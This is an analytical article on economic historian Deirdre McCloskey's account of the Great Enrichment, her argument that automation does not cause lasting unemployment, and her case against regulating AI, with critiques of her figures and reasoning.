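# Deirdre McCloskey on automation and artificial intelligence

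## McCloskey's account of the Great Enrichment and her interviews on technology

Deirdre Nansen McCloskey is an American economic historian who holds the Isaiah Berlin Chair in Liberal Thought at the Cato Institute, a libertarian research organisation in Washington, D.C. She trained at Harvard in the 1960s and, as she recalls in the Institute for New Economic Thinking's *Interview with Deirdre McCloskey* (2017), spent about ten years studying the performance of British industry in the late nineteenth century before turning to larger questions. Her best-known work is *The Bourgeois Era*, a trilogy published between 2006 and 2016 on how the modern world got rich. Her views on technology grow out of that explanation of modern wealth. She holds that automation does not cause lasting unemployment, that artificial intelligence is a new case of something very old, and that governments should not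 rush to regulate it.

### The size of the rise

McCloskey calls the rise in real income per person since about 1800 the Great Enrichment. In *Liberalism Caused the Great Enrichment*, a paper she first presented in 2021, she writes that the average person worldwide had previously lived on $2 or $3 a day in today's prices, which had to cover everything, including housing. Holland, Britain and the young United States had reached perhaps $6 a day. Incomes in earlier societies had sometimes doubled and then fallen again.

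McCloskey usually puts the rise in income that followed at 3,000 percent, but the figure does not always refer to the same people. In an October 2025 post on her website, she applies it to the average person in the world. The page for the podcast *Second Interview with Professor Deirdre McCloskey* (2020) applies it to "places like Britain and Japan and Finland". A 3,000 percent rise multiplies income by 31, and her dollar figures for the world imply a smaller increase. Her paper has the world average rising from $2 or $3 a day to $45 or $50, which she rounds to a factor of 20 (the extremes are 15 and 25). The summary of a University of Chicago podcast, the Becker Friedman Institute's *Liberalism and the Great Enrichment* (2025), gives a 25-fold rise from $2 to $50, or 2,400 percent.

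The larger figure fits rich countries better, though the increase still depends on the starting point. In 2016 McCloskey put the average American at $130 a day, which is a 43-fold rise from $3 but about a 22-fold rise from the $6 she gives for the richest countries in 1800. In a 2015 journal article she gave a higher estimate, "a factor of upwards of a hundred". Her largest figures include improvements in the quality of goods, which ordinary price indexes measure poorly.

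So 3,000 percent is a reasonable round number for the rich countries but too high for the world. The difference matters little to her argument, because twentyfold growth over 220 years is roughly 1.4 percent a year and thirtyfold growth is a little over 1.5 percent, and both far exceed any growth before 1800.

### Why she rejects capital and exploitation

The political scientist Yascha Mounk interviewed McCloskey for his podcast in July 2026. She began by telling him that the two conventional explanations of this growth both attribute it to the accumulation of capital. In the left's version, employers and empires exploited workers, colonies and slaves and invested the surplus, while in the right's version, thrifty capitalists saved and invested.

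McCloskey objects on historical and economic grounds to the idea that investment caused the Great Enrichment. She argues that people have always invested without producing such an enrichment. They terraced mountainsides for rice and built Roman roads, and medieval peasants saved a large part of each harvest for seed. Investment also has diminishing returns, since each further unit of the same capital adds less than the one before. She told Mounk that a second car is nice to have, a third is junk and a fourth is a burden.

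A textbook approximation, which McCloskey does not use herself, illustrates how quickly returns to capital diminish. If output per worker rises with the cube root of capital per worker, multiplying income by 20 through capital alone would take 8,000 times as much capital per worker. In McCloskey's account, invention is what keeps making new capital worth having.

Exploitation fails to explain the Great Enrichment for the same reasons, since its supposed role was only to supply the capital. It also long predates the enrichment. In *How Freedom Made Us Rich*, an August 2017 interview with the libertarian magazine *Reason*, McCloskey remarked that trade and slavery had been around since Cain and Abel.

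In her paper, McCloskey turns this into a general method. She rejects any proposed cause that does not fit the Enrichment's date, place and size. Common law and saving are too old. Science, Christianity and overseas empire were too widespread, since Italy had science, Russia had Christianity and Portugal had an empire, yet the Enrichment began in none of them. The measured effects of railways, banking and schooling were too small. She writes that citing such things is like explaining a barn fire by the oxygen in the air when a boy has just dropped a lit cigarette in the straw.

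The method works well for ruling out single causes, but less well for ruling out combinations. Italy had science and Portugal had an empire, but neither case shows what happens in a country with both, along with coal and a large home market. Britain may have been the first place to have enough of these old factors at once.

### Equality of permission

After rejecting other explanations for the Great Enrichment, McCloskey attributes it to the idea that ordinary people may try things without asking a master or an official. She calls this equality of permission, which is also the title of her next book, announced for 2026 by the Institute of Economic Affairs, a London think tank. In an interview at Boise State University that year, she distinguished it from equal incomes and from equal opportunities, which she thinks are out of reach because people differ in intelligence, family and nation.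 Her usual example is hairdressing: people have permission if they can open a salon where and when they like, but not if they need a licence to braid hair.

In McCloskey's account, permission to try new ideas led to riches in a few steps. Inherited hierarchy weakened somewhat, first in Holland and then in Britain and its American colonies. More people "had a go", a British phrase she likes. Most of their ideas failed, but the ones that customers would pay for attracted capital. Somebody had to think of a railway between Manchester and Liverpool before anyone had a reason to save for one.

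McCloskey attributes the place and timing of the Great Enrichment to accidents. In *The Bourgeois Era*, a podcast with two Cato hosts (McCloskey, Powell and Burrus 2016), she listed the spread of reading, the Reformation, the Dutch revolt against Spain, and the English, American and French revolutions, and said that any of them could easily have gone the other way. The radical Protestants interest her most, because of how they ran their churches rather than their doctrine. Quakers worshipped without a minister, and people who had managed without bishops might question whether they needed other authorities.

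Mounk asked why so little equality was enough to start the Enrichment, when women, workers and colonial subjects still lived under steep hierarchies in 1850. McCloskey replied that equality came slowly, with the abolition of slavery in the British Empire in 1833 as the first great victory and women's freedom much later. That is fair as history, but she gives no figure for how much permission was needed to start the Enrichment, or for how many people.

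In the Benson Center's *Deirdre McCloskey, How Capitalism Cultivates Virtue*, a podcast transcript from after her 2020 book with Art Carden, Shilo Brooks pressed McCloskey on whether she was reducing many causes to one. Brooks, who teaches political theory to engineers at the University of Colorado, added that Nietzsche thought this was a philosopher's way of tyrannising over the world. McCloskey replied that a falling pen accelerates at 32 feet per second squared, and that air resistance plays only a small part. Scholars, she said, should look for the biggest cause, "90% of the explanation". She conceded that her account is in a way monocausal, and defended this by arguing that thought comes before action.

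The pen is a poor model for the Enrichment because a physicist can measure the drag on a pen and show that it is small, while nobody has a comparable measurement of how much of the Enrichment came from liberty and how much from everything else. The priority of thought doesn't settle much either. Someone imagined the railway before anyone paid for it, but that doesn't explain why so many people were imagining things in Britain in 1800.

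Her own paper contains a better answer. It compares liberalism to the spring of a watch, and investment, law and habit to the gears. A watch needs both, so it makes no sense to ask what percentage of the timekeeping is due to the spring, though one can still ask which part was new. This claim fits her statement in a 2017 letter to an accounting historian that "[j]oint sufficiency is what we seek," and it is more modest than the 90 percent claim.

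### The dispute with Mokyr over science

The closest rival to McCloskey's explanation comes from her friend Joel Mokyr, an economic historian who shared the 2025 Nobel prize in economics. His explanation also starts from ideas, and in the 2017 Reason interview she counted him in the "little tiny group" of colleagues who think ideas matter. Mokyr, as she and Mounk describe his view, credits science, while McCloskey credits the freedom and respect that merchants, tinkerers and other commoners came to enjoy.

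McCloskey told Mounk that reinforced concrete and better roads owed nothing to science, and that labourers dug most of Britain's canals by hand. The steam engine did depend on the idea that air has weight, but she said steam was not very important until well into the nineteenth century, citing the earlier historian John Clapham's finding that most British manufacturing at mid-century still ran on handicraft or water power. The great triumph of high science at the time was explaining the motion of the planets, which did not help mill owners.

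Her point about steam concerns when the engine mattered to the economy, not where it came from, so it weakens the case for science less than she suggests. Mounk also made a broader version of that case, suggesting that the builder who experimented with concrete may have had no degree but still absorbed an empirical habit of mind from two or three centuries of scientific inquiry. McCloskey rejected this, saying that people have always tried things out. She cited the cooks who created French cuisine and the English peasants in their open fields, the subject of a book she had just finished after working on it since 1970. She said that calling the method new is "a calumny on our ancestors".

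McCloskey also argued against capital on the grounds that something old cannot explain something new, and the argument works about as well against experiment. If experiment is ancient, something else must have been new, and she thinks it was a society that lets people voice their doubts and act on them. Her example is the Dutch, who became free before their commerce and science flourished. She does not address whether people in 1750 had begun to experiment more systematically, or to share the results more widely, than their grandparents had.

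McCloskey said that a lot of innovation now does come from science, and that the disagreement is about the eighteenth and nineteenth centuries. Even for the present, she objects to treating "science and technology" as one word, because doing so flatters university scholars and leaves out the worker on a Toyota factory floor who makes a suggestion.

### China

China is a hard case for McCloskey's theory that freedom makes people inventive, and Mounk raised it with her in two stages, beginning with growth. China has grown faster than perhaps any country in history, without free speech and under a party that ranks officials above merchants, though it did acquire a market under Deng Xiaoping. Mounk asked whether her theory therefore included conditions that growth does not require.

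McCloskey replied that the devices China adopted, such as the electric light, came from free societies, because "Slaves don't invent as much." She added that after 1978 the Communist Party itself declared that making money was glorious, so China had its own change in attitude toward commerce while the party stayed in charge. People could open a store, start a factory or move if they paid off the local official, and some 200 million moved from the interior to the coast. They were still not completely free; many, for example, live in Beijing without the permission the law requires.

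Mounk then argued against the first of these answers. He said that borrowed technology explains China's progress in the 1980s and 1990s, and copying explains much of it in the 2000s, but that China now competes at the technological frontier. He judged it somewhat behind the United States in artificial intelligence but well ahead of Western Europe, and arguably ahead of everyone in robotics and electric cars. His argument implies that either innovation does not need liberal values or China has them in some form.

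She chose a version of the second. She said that if people in a Chinese research university can freely entertain ideas, meaning "ideas about the technology that they're focusing on" rather than ideas about politics or society, then "you get the same effect". In her view, old-style hierarchy stops innovation only where it reaches down into the details of a society. She said nothing further about AI or robots, and turned to electric cars, which she thinks America and Europe should let in, and to housing, where she finds builders freer in China than in Britain or the United States. She added that it remained a tragedy that the Chinese do not have equality of permission in all things, that China's income per head is still only about Brazil's, and that Xi Jinping would probably stop it from rising.

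McCloskey's paper already makes this distinction. It says that China and India adopted liberalism "at any rate in the economy", and it counts their growth as evidence for her side. Her claim about origins is also unaffected, because the Chinese Communist Party's ability to borrow the results of liberty in 1978 doesn't show who could have produced them in 1800.

Minutes earlier in the same interview, McCloskey had made the general claim that free speech, free movement and free contracting make for a scientific and technological explosion. Her answer about China implies that freedom inside the laboratory is enough. That freedom fits poorly with the word "equality", because engineers in a field that the party has chosen to leave alone are working with an official's permission, which the official can withdraw. China seems to show that permission is enough, even if it is unequal and no one has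 a right to it.

Her argument also risks being circular. Her answer began with "if", and she offered no evidence on how free Chinese AI or robotics researchers are. Unless someone measures that freedom separately from the inventions, any Chinese success can be taken as proof that the field was free, and the theory can't be refuted. Her remark about Xi is more useful because it could turn out to be wrong. If Chinese firms continue to lead in robotics and electric cars through another decade of tightening political control, and that control reaches the laboratories, her thesis will be hard to defend.

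### Robots and other machines in the interviews

*Interviews, Dialogues, & Trialogues* lists 88 conversations with McCloskey and profiles of her up to January 2021. When machines come up, it is usually because the interviewer asked about them, and her answers are brief.

The longest exchange on robots is in her 2017 interview with Reason. Nick Gillespie described economists who think that innovation has run its course and that society must find something to do for people "replaced by robots", and asked what was wrong with that. "I think it's just completely wrong," she said. She made fun of a chart of labour's falling share of national income in *Average Is Over*, by her friend Tyler Cowen, saying that on a close look the share falls from 63 to 61 percent. She dismissed Robert Gordon's forecast of slow American growth, recalled that John Stuart Mill had also expected growth to stop, and predicted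 that engineers in a richer China and India would invent things that benefit Americans.

Gillespie raised two conflicting worries, that the economy has run out of inventions and that inventions put people out of work. Nearly all of McCloskey's reply concerns the first, and only the figure for labour's share relates to the second.

Elsewhere she deals with jobs in a sentence or two. In the 2016 podcast she said that some on the left had always believed "mechanization causes unemployment, which it doesn't". In November 2019 she told the same hosts that about 14 percent of American jobs disappear for good every year. Her example was video stores, which by her count employed 130,000 people in 2000 and none by 2019. She said those workers had not ended up standing in the street. At Boise State in 2026, a student interviewer asked what she would say to people who feel that opportunity is shrinking.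 "It's not true that there is great technological unemployment," McCloskey answered, repeating the 14 percent figure as one job in seven. She advised thinking about a lifetime of work, not only a first job.

Brooks, with social media in mind, asked McCloskey whether the innovations that liberalism nurtures might eventually undermine it. "I don't think we need to control innovations," she said. She described steering a technology like a car as an engineer's idea and compared it to centrally planning the English language or friendship. Asked about the threat to liberalism, she first said no, then said that it could happen but need not. She said people had made the same complaints about writing and about the printing press, which produced sermons as well as pornography and scandal. When Brooks objected that Silicon Valley had made every human being a publisher, she replied that people had said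 the same about printing.

The printing press is an odd example for McCloskey to offer as reassurance. In the same conversation, she named it as a cause of the Reformation and said that liberalism arose from the exhaustion after wars of religion that had killed a third of Germany's population. By her account, things eventually turned out well, but people who worry about a new technology may well be worrying about the kind of terrible period that came first.

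McCloskey says almost nothing about artificial intelligence itself in the interviews. Her fullest statements are in print, in a 2017 article on jobs and in short pieces on AI from 2023 and 2024, the first of which is *The AI Panic is Insane* (McCloskey, 2023).

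## Her argument that automation does not cause lasting unemployment

McCloskey argued that automation does not cause lasting unemployment in a short article, *The Myth of Technological Unemployment*, for the August/September 2017 issue of Reason. Technological unemployment is lasting joblessness caused by machines taking over paid work. She criticises Gordon and Cowen again, and says that the economists David Ricardo and John Maynard Keynes also expected technology to destroy jobs and "were wrong."

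### Better tools, cheaper goods and the historical record

McCloskey concludes that automation has raised real wages, "correctly measured", because a person with a better tool can produce more. In her example of a car factory, some workers leave the assembly line for better-paid jobs monitoring the robots. Others leave the industry, and their pay buys more because robots have made goods much cheaper.

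The claim about wages holds only if higher output per worker also makes firms want more workers. Suppose 100 people make 1,000 shirts a day, and a new machine lets ten people make as many. Output per worker has risen tenfold, but unless the factory sells far more shirts, it has no reason to compete for workers. In *Learning from Ricardo and Thompson*, Acemoglu and Johnson (2024) argue that automation can raise wages only when new tasks make workers more valuable or related industries hire enough of them.

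McCloskey allows that some displaced workers end up earning less. She thinks this is probably because their union had won them more than they could earn elsewhere, at the expense of car buyers who were sometimes poorer than they were. She also answers a question that Walter Reuther, a former president of the United Auto Workers, supposedly asked a manager when a Ford plant installed robots: "How are you going to get them to buy Fords?" She replies that car workers are a trivial share of car buyers. That is a good answer for one industry, but if most industries automated at once, workers would be most of the customers, and their spending would depend on whether they had found other jobs.

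McCloskey argues from history that workers displaced by automation find other work. In 1800 four out of five Americans worked on farms, and now one in 50 does, but the other 78 percent did not end up unemployed. (Donald Boudreaux, a George Mason University economist who shares her view, puts the figures at 75 percent and under 1.5 percent in *Robots Are Nothing New*.) Railways employed one American worker in 20 in 1910. AT&T alone had 350,000 manual telephone operators in the late 1940s, and hundreds of thousands of elevator operators lost their jobs in the 1950s when passengers began pushing the buttons themselves. If such workers had never found other jobs, she writes, unemployment would be 50 percent and climbing, but it is about 5 percent, or 10 percent in a bad year.

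The farm example is by far the largest, but also the slowest. A fall of 78 percentage points over 217 years is about a third of a point a year, so much of it could have happened as farmers' children took up other work. The example is good evidence that people do not run out of things to do for pay, but weaker evidence that a 45-year-old whose trade disappears in five years will find other work.

### The job-loss calculation

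McCloskey's main calculation is about how fast jobs disappear. She writes that 1.7 million of America's roughly 160 million civilian jobs vanish every month. The news usually reports the net change, jobs created minus jobs ended, which might be a gain of 200,000 in a good month. She thinks the relevant number is gross job loss, which counts all the jobs that end without subtracting the new ones.

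Dividing 1.7 million by 160 million gives about 1.1 percent a month, or nearly 13 percent a year. If everyone who lost a job stayed jobless, a third of the workforce would be out of work in about 31 months. (This is simple interest, as she notes. If the same percentage of the remaining jobs were lost each month, it would take 38 months.) Unemployment doesn't rise like this, so most people who lose jobs must find others.

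Her figure of 1.7 million matches the Bureau of Labor Statistics' count of layoffs and discharges, which ranged from 1.66 to 1.82 million a month in 2017 (*Job Openings and Labor Turnover*, 2018). The total for the year was 20.7 million, or 14.1 percent of employment, which is probably the source of the 14 percent figure she has used since.

However, McCloskey describes these as positions that "are no longer available", while the bureau counts dismissals. Its count includes people fired for cause, seasonal workers whose season has ended, and workers laid off for more than a week and then recalled. A waiter fired for lateness and replaced the next day is one of the 1.7 million, though his position still exists.

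Another series, from the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Business Employment Dynamics* (2026), comes closer to what McCloskey means. It counts gross job losses, which are the jobs that disappear when private workplaces shrink or close. There were 7.3 million in the first quarter of 2026, against 7.4 million gross job gains. Those losses average about 2.4 million a month, more than McCloskey's figure, but they include jobs that come back, such as those at a seasonal business that closes and reopens.

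The bureau also counts jobs at workplaces that close and stay closed for at least a year. There were 923,000 of these in the second quarter of 2025, an annual rate of about 2.8 percent of private employment. This is a very low estimate of permanent job loss, because it leaves out every position eliminated at workplaces that stay open. Even so, at that rate a third of all jobs would be gone in about 12 years. McCloskey used the wrong series, but her argument still holds with these figures.

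The calculation shows that losing a job does not usually mean permanent unemployment, but few people claim that it does. Her numbers are compatible with the more modest fear that some workers never find another job. If 2 percent of the people in her count never worked again, that would be about 400,000 people a year and 4 million in a decade, and total employment could still grow. Her figure also covers job losses from every cause, including mergers and failed restaurants. A cook whose restaurant closes can cook somewhere else, but that is little evidence about the prospects of someone whose skill no longer has a market.

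Unemployment also depends on hiring, which gross job loss doesn't measure. The bureau's annual table in *Hires and quits rose in 2017* (2018) shows that between 2007 and 2009, during the financial crisis, layoffs and discharges rose from 22.0 to 26.6 million a year, while hires fell from 62.2 to 46.2 million. Hiring fell partly because fewer people were quitting and leaving vacancies behind. Still, a technology that mainly led firms to stop hiring could do a lot of damage without much change in gross job loss, the number McCloskey looks at.

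### Work as persuasion

The calculation shows that new jobs appear, but not what kind of work they involve. In a passage from *Bourgeois Equality* (2016) quoted on the economics blog Cafe Hayek, McCloskey predicts that work will be more and more about making decisions and changing minds, and less about "implementation by hand". She thinks many intelligent economists have feared technological unemployment because they don't count persuasion as part of the national product.

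Her estimate of how much work is persuasion comes from a 1995 paper with the economist Arjo Klamer, *One Quarter of GDP Is Persuasion*. They took a government table of employed Americans by occupation, guessed what fraction of the work in each occupation was persuasion, and added up the results. Gerry Antioch, an Australian Treasury official, reproduces their figures for 1993 in *Revisiting McCloskey and Klamer after a quarter of a century*.

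| Share of work counted as persuasion | Main occupations | Full-time equivalent persuaders (millions) |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | Lawyers, public relations specialists, actors, social and religious workers | 2.2 |
| 75% | Managers, supervisors, salespeople, teachers | 26.0 |
| 50% | Police, health workers, claims adjusters, writers | 3.0 |
| 25% | Natural scientists, legal assistants | 0.2 |

The total is 31.3 million out of 119.3 million workers, or 26 percent. Nearly all of it depends on the 75 percent weight. If managers, salespeople and the others in that group spent half their effort on persuasion, the total would fall to 19 percent.

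McCloskey acknowledges that the weights involve guesswork, and in *Hayekian Liberalism Expressed in Speech Made Us Rich and Free* (2019) she suggests checking them by riding along in squad cars and shadowing managers. She also repeats the calculation with lower weights for teachers, police and health workers, and again gets about a quarter. She points out that weighting workers by their pay would raise the figure, since managers earn more than the people they manage.

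The title of the 1995 paper is stronger than the occupational table supports. A quarter of employment is not a quarter of GDP, because labour receives only about 60 percent of American national income. Klamer and McCloskey also observed that "talkie" industries such as trade, finance and government made up 58 percent of GDP in 1991, and conjectured that about a quarter of GDP went on persuasion. When McCloskey later estimated persuasion's share of each industry for 2004, she got a total of about 17 percent of GDP.

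The trend matters more than the level for her argument about jobs. Using the original weights, Antioch found 29 percent in 2003 and 30 percent in 2009. The rise from 26 percent in 1993 is hard to interpret because the government changed its occupational categories in between, and the new ones included more jobs that involve some persuasion. McCloskey wrote that the share had, "somewhat surprisingly", not risen much between about 1990 and 2007.

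In the same article she predicts that eventually everyone will work at "sweet talk". At the pace Antioch found between 2003 and 2009, that would take more than 400 years. She has better support in a longer series by the economists John Wallis and Douglass North, who estimated that the cost of negotiating and enforcing contracts rose from a quarter of American national income in 1870 to over half in 1970. She cautions that their total includes police and prisons, which are only partly talk.

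Persuasion is clearly a large part of paid work, and economists who think only of factories will underestimate how much work there is for people to do. But the estimate does not show that people who lose manual jobs move into persuasion, or that they are good at it. It is also reassuring only while people remain better or cheaper persuaders than machines, and AI has made that much less certain.

### What Ricardo and Keynes argued

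McCloskey dismisses Ricardo and Keynes briefly and leaves out how much they agreed with her. In 1821, Ricardo added a chapter on machinery to the third edition of *On The Principles of Political Economy and Taxation*. He began with his old opinion, which was close to hers. He had thought that machines made goods cheaper, so workers could buy more with the same wages, and that if stocking makers lost their jobs, the capital that had paid their wages would go to employing them on something else. But he now believed that machinery was often "very injurious" to workers, and he gave a numerical example.

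A capitalist has £20,000, with £7,000 in buildings and tools and £13,000 for wages. Each year his workers produce £15,000 worth of food and other necessities. He consumes £2,000 as profit and has £13,000 to pay them again. One year he sets half of them to building a machine, and ends the year with a machine worth £7,500 and only £7,500 worth of necessities. He takes his usual £2,000, which leaves £5,500 for wages. His capital is still worth £20,000 and his profit is the same, so he has no reason to regret the machine. But he can now employ fewer than half as many workers.

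Ricardo did not think the damage had to last. Cheaper goods would allow capitalists to save more, and their savings would employ more people. He explained that he had imagined a sudden invention to make the principle clear, but that real inventions come gradually. He expected new savings to restore the demand for labour before long. He also opposed discouraging machinery, because capital would then go abroad and employ nobody at home. Mokyr (2022), in *Is this time different*, also notes that Ricardo did not consider technological unemployment a necessary result. Ricardo's views on the long run and on policy were therefore largely the same as McCloskey's, but he held that workers who feared machines were often right about their own interests.

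Keynes popularised the phrase "technological unemployment" in *Economic Possibilities for our Grandchildren* (1930). He defined it as unemployment that arises when ways of saving labour are "outrunning the pace at which we can find new uses for labour", and called it "only a temporary phase of maladjustment". He predicted that living standards in progressive countries would rise four- to eightfold in a century. People might then share the remaining work in fifteen-hour weeks, and their main difficulty would be how to use their leisure. As McCloskey suggests, he expected less work, but he thought this would be a result of wealth.

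### Wages in early industrial Britain

Ricardo and Keynes both described a painful transition, and Britain's experience suggests that such a transition can last longer than a working life. The economic historian Robert Allen calls the early nineteenth century "Engels' pause", after Friedrich Engels, who described the condition of English workers in the 1840s. Between 1780 and 1840, output per worker rose 46 percent while real wages rose only 12 percent, or about 0.2 percent a year, according to Allen's figures, quoted in Conversable Economist's *Is the US Economy Having an Engels' Pause* (2019). Allen (2009) adds in *Engels' pause* that the profit rate doubled in the first half of the nineteenth century, and that wages began to keep up with productivity only after mid-century.

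Some workers did much worse than the average. MIT Stone Center's *Industrial Revolution and AI* (2026) recounts that handloom weavers at first benefited from mechanisation, because spinning machines made their yarn cheaper. Then power looms took over weaving, and the handloom weavers' pay and working conditions deteriorated. Acemoglu and Johnson note that cotton weavers' real wages did not rise for decades, even though cotton became one of the largest industries in Britain. McCloskey's explanation for displaced car workers, that a union had pushed up their old pay, does not fit weavers who had prospered because yarn was cheap. Acemoglu and Johnson take nearly the opposite view of bargaining power, arguing that wages are unlikely to rise when workers cannot push for a share of the gains.

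The economic historian Nicholas Crafts disputes part of this account. In *Slow real wage growth during the Industrial Revolution* (2022), he agrees that output per worker grew faster than what workers could buy with their earnings, but finds that labour's share of national income changed little. Both can be true because wages roughly kept up with productivity when adjusted for the prices of what workers produced, but not when adjusted for the prices of what they bought. In the working-paper version, Crafts concludes that economists who want a historical example of machines seriously reducing labour's share "must look elsewhere".

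If Crafts is right, employers did not capture the gains at workers' expense, which supports McCloskey's argument. But his explanation weakens her claim that cheaper goods raise everyone's buying power, because cheap cloth does little for a family that spends most of its income on other things.

None of this is evidence of mass unemployment, so her central claim stands. Her claim about wages is true of the past two centuries, but it did not hold for many people over their whole careers. The MIT Shaping the Future of Work Initiative, summarising Acemoglu and Johnson's work, reports that automation since 1980 has also lowered real wages for the workers it affected. McCloskey's calculation cannot measure this kind of loss. If a machinist becomes a security guard at half the pay, one job has ended and another has begun, and the unemployment rate is unchanged.

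### Flexible labour markets and the safety net

McCloskey's policy advice in the 2017 article follows from her confidence that people will find new work. She wants labour laws to be flexible and workers to decide for themselves how to retrain and where to live, as hundreds of thousands did by moving to North Dakota during its oil boom. She opposes retraining directed from Washington because officials do not know the future and will train "machinists for companies that won't exist". Stopping innovation would save jobs, she says, but would also freeze incomes, which would not help the poor or the young. She blames youth unemployment of 50 percent among Greeks and black South Africans on job protection for older workers.

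She also writes that "we can't subsidize 1.7 million people a month". By her own argument, though, most of those people soon find other jobs, so supporting them until then would be fairly cheap.

The article ends with an appeal to John Rawls, the American philosopher who proposed judging a society as if one did not know one's own place in it. McCloskey asks readers to choose between two societies. In one, the law protects all jobs, bureaucrats hand out subsidies, and the economy stagnates as she says France's has. In the other, labour laws are flexible and growth makes the poorest better off. The choice between these two is easy, but she leaves out a society in which firms can dismiss workers freely and the state supports them until they find other work. Someone who might turn out to be a handloom weaver would have good reason to prefer that society.

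Mounk argued for a similar combination in their July 2026 interview, although he was discussing the welfare state in general and did not mention automation. He recalled John Stuart Mill's image of a perfectly fair race in which the winner receives great riches and the last few runners are shot. Mounk said that fair rules do not make such a race acceptable. He suggested that a society could have free markets and also provide schooling, pensions, help for disabled people and unemployment benefits.

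McCloskey replied that she used to think so too but had slowly become convinced that a safety net has "grave dangers". Her example was Sweden, where she said 78 percent of production passed through the state before a crisis in the 1990s led the country to liberalise. She also objected that interest groups capture social spending. She pointed to the lobbyists' offices behind her in Washington and said that most aid supposedly meant for the poor, such as farm subsidies, goes to the rich. She would be happy with a "ten percent government that really did help poor people".

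The Swedish example supports Mounk's position at least as well as McCloskey's. The reform she praised was school vouchers, under which the state still pays for education but families choose the school, and she called the country "a nice example of trying to get the balance right". Her point about lobbyists is a reason to design benefits carefully, and drug companies and rich farmers would find it harder to capture cash for people who have lost their jobs than to capture subsidies. She did not respond when Mounk mentioned unemployment benefits. She said she was "all for" helping people who cannot take care of themselves, but did not say whether that includes a healthy 50-year-old whose trade has disappeared.

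## Her argument that AI is nothing new and should not be regulated

McCloskey sets out her view of AI in two short pieces. In her July 2023 column *The AI Panic is Insane*, she told Brazilian readers that Americans were "going insane about artificial intelligence" and that Congress might regulate it, "always a worrying sign of a panic attack". She was reacting to a public statement from May of that year. According to *The True Threat of Artificial Intelligence* (Morozov 2023), more than 350 technology executives, researchers and academics signed it. They wrote that "[m]itigating the risk of extinction from A.I. should be a global priority", alongside pandemics and nuclear war.

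The English text of the column comes from a blog repost with some copying errors ("computer with root" must be "computer with robot"). The column probably first appeared in Folha de São Paulo, which published about a hundred of McCloskey's short weekly essays in Portuguese. Ethos Press's *Liberdade* (2025) collects those essays in English, but the publisher's page does not list their titles, so the repost is the only version to cite.

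Her second piece, "AI Is Nothing New", appeared in Reason in May 2024 as part of the forum *Is AI Like the Internet, or Something Stranger?*, which also included Brin, Hanson and Godwin. Most writers in the forum compared AI to one thing, such as nuclear power or the early web, but McCloskey compared it to nearly everything. She joked that she would lose her union card as a historian if she did not quote the line from Ecclesiastes that there is "no new thing under the sun".

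### Removing the word "computer"

In her Reason piece, McCloskey quotes a definition of AI as "a system able to perform tasks that normally require human intelligence", such as recognising speech or translating, and pretends to be amazed. She then admits that she cheated by leaving out the word "computer" before "system". She grants that AI with computers is "pretty cool, and pretty new", but argues that without that word the definition fits many old things. A phrase book translates between languages, though clumsily, a bow and arrow does some of the work of hurling a small spear, and writing reproduces speech. She describes AI without the computer as "human creativity frozen in human practices and human machines", and concludes that readers should calm down and "watch out for regulation".

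She seems to reason that AI does what normally takes human intelligence, that many old tools do too, and that people have lived with those tools and mostly gained from them, so neither alarm nor new laws are needed. She states the first and last steps and leaves the reader to infer the ones between.

In her 2023 column, McCloskey fills in part of the argument with a passage from the philosopher Alfred North Whitehead, who wrote in 1911 that civilisation advances as people learn to perform a greater number of important operations "without thinking of them". She applies this to tools such as the bow, which takes over part of the aiming, and the punched cards used in Belgian rug making, which saved the weaver from thinking about which colour came next. The liberal economist Friedrich Hayek had quoted the same passage in 1945 to praise the price system.

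Whitehead himself was discussing mathematical notation. He went on to compare acts of thought to cavalry charges, which an army can make only a few times and should save for decisive moments. On that view, a good tool frees people to think about what matters most. His remark is less reassuring about a tool that also makes the decisive choices.

### Whether an old category means a small risk

Defining something more broadly does not show that its risks are small. Prams and tanks are both vehicles, but the safety record of prams is little evidence of how safe tanks are.

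McCloskey would do better to argue from the track record of past inventions. People have feared many that turned out to do far more good than harm, so novelty alone is a weak reason for fear. Her own institute, Cato, published a version of this argument in November 2026, *Artificial Intelligence Is Scary* (Schlott 2026). But the track record helps only if AI resembles those inventions, a premise that McCloskey's argument depends on but that she leaves out. The economist Amar Bhidé defended it in April 2024 in Project Syndicate's *The Boring Truth About AI*, writing that AI was less like nuclear weapons than like telephony or vaccines, which evolved slowly. His comparison is weaker now, because AI has since advanced much faster than telephones or vaccines ever did.

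Her examples also differ from current AI because an AI agent receives a goal and works out the steps itself, including steps its user never thought of. An archer picks the target, and the arrow stops when it lands. Even the punched-card loom, the example closest to a modern computer, needed somebody to punch every card. In a comment on *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement by employees of AI companies, the computer scientist Dawn Song wrote that the leading agents can now find and exploit flaws in real software. That ability makes agents a poor match for a phrase book, but it does not prove that they will do great harm, because people can also use it to repair software.

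### Language as the most dangerous machine

McCloskey's strongest example is language, which she calls "probably the most dangerous artificial intelligence machine ever". Language is powerful and can do terrible harm, and nobody is in charge of it. She describes Portuguese as a tool that humans made but did not design, an idea that liberals have applied to markets and law since the Scottish Enlightenment. Millions of speakers changed Portuguese a little at a time, much as Brazilians changed their music and cooking, and no ministry could have planned the result. She ends the column by observing that technology leaders can use scary language to drive people insane. She asks whether the state should therefore regulate language, and answers "No."

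Liberal states do regulate some uses of language, though. They punish fraud, perjury and threats, and they let people sue over damaging lies. These laws don't regulate language itself, and they mostly apply after the harm is done. The example of language therefore supports laws against harmful uses of AI rather than laws about how it is built, which is a narrower conclusion than McCloskey draws.

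AI also differs from language in who makes it. No company owns Portuguese, and a new expression spreads only as fast as speakers choose to adopt it, whereas a handful of companies train the leading AI models and any of them can release a new one to millions of people in a day. McCloskey's phrase about human manufacture without human design fits these models quite well, since engineers train them and do not write out their behaviour line by line. The lack of a designer is reassuring in language because so many people try out each change before it takes hold, but in AI it means that a company may release something it does not fully understand.

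### Face recognition, cars and atomic bombs

McCloskey concedes more than her titles suggest. In Reason she imagines computers that recognise faces, so that police don't have to fumble with identity cards and the Chinese Communist Party can watch every Chinese person around the clock. She adds "Oh, wait" as a joke, but the example counts against the claim that AI is nothing new. Police officers could always recognise faces, but there were too few of them to watch a whole population, and cheap computing removed that limit.

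The wrongdoer here is a state, which fits her general outlook. But when she warns about regulation, she does not distinguish rules that bind citizens from those that bind governments. A law barring the police from using face recognition would regulate AI, and a liberal might well want one.

In the column she concedes that arrows and cars "can get out of hand, and make us go extinct", and says the same of many other novelties, including atomic bombs and sailing warships. She offers this as a reason to stay calm. But neither arrows nor cars could ever have killed everyone, so most of the list has little to do with extinction.

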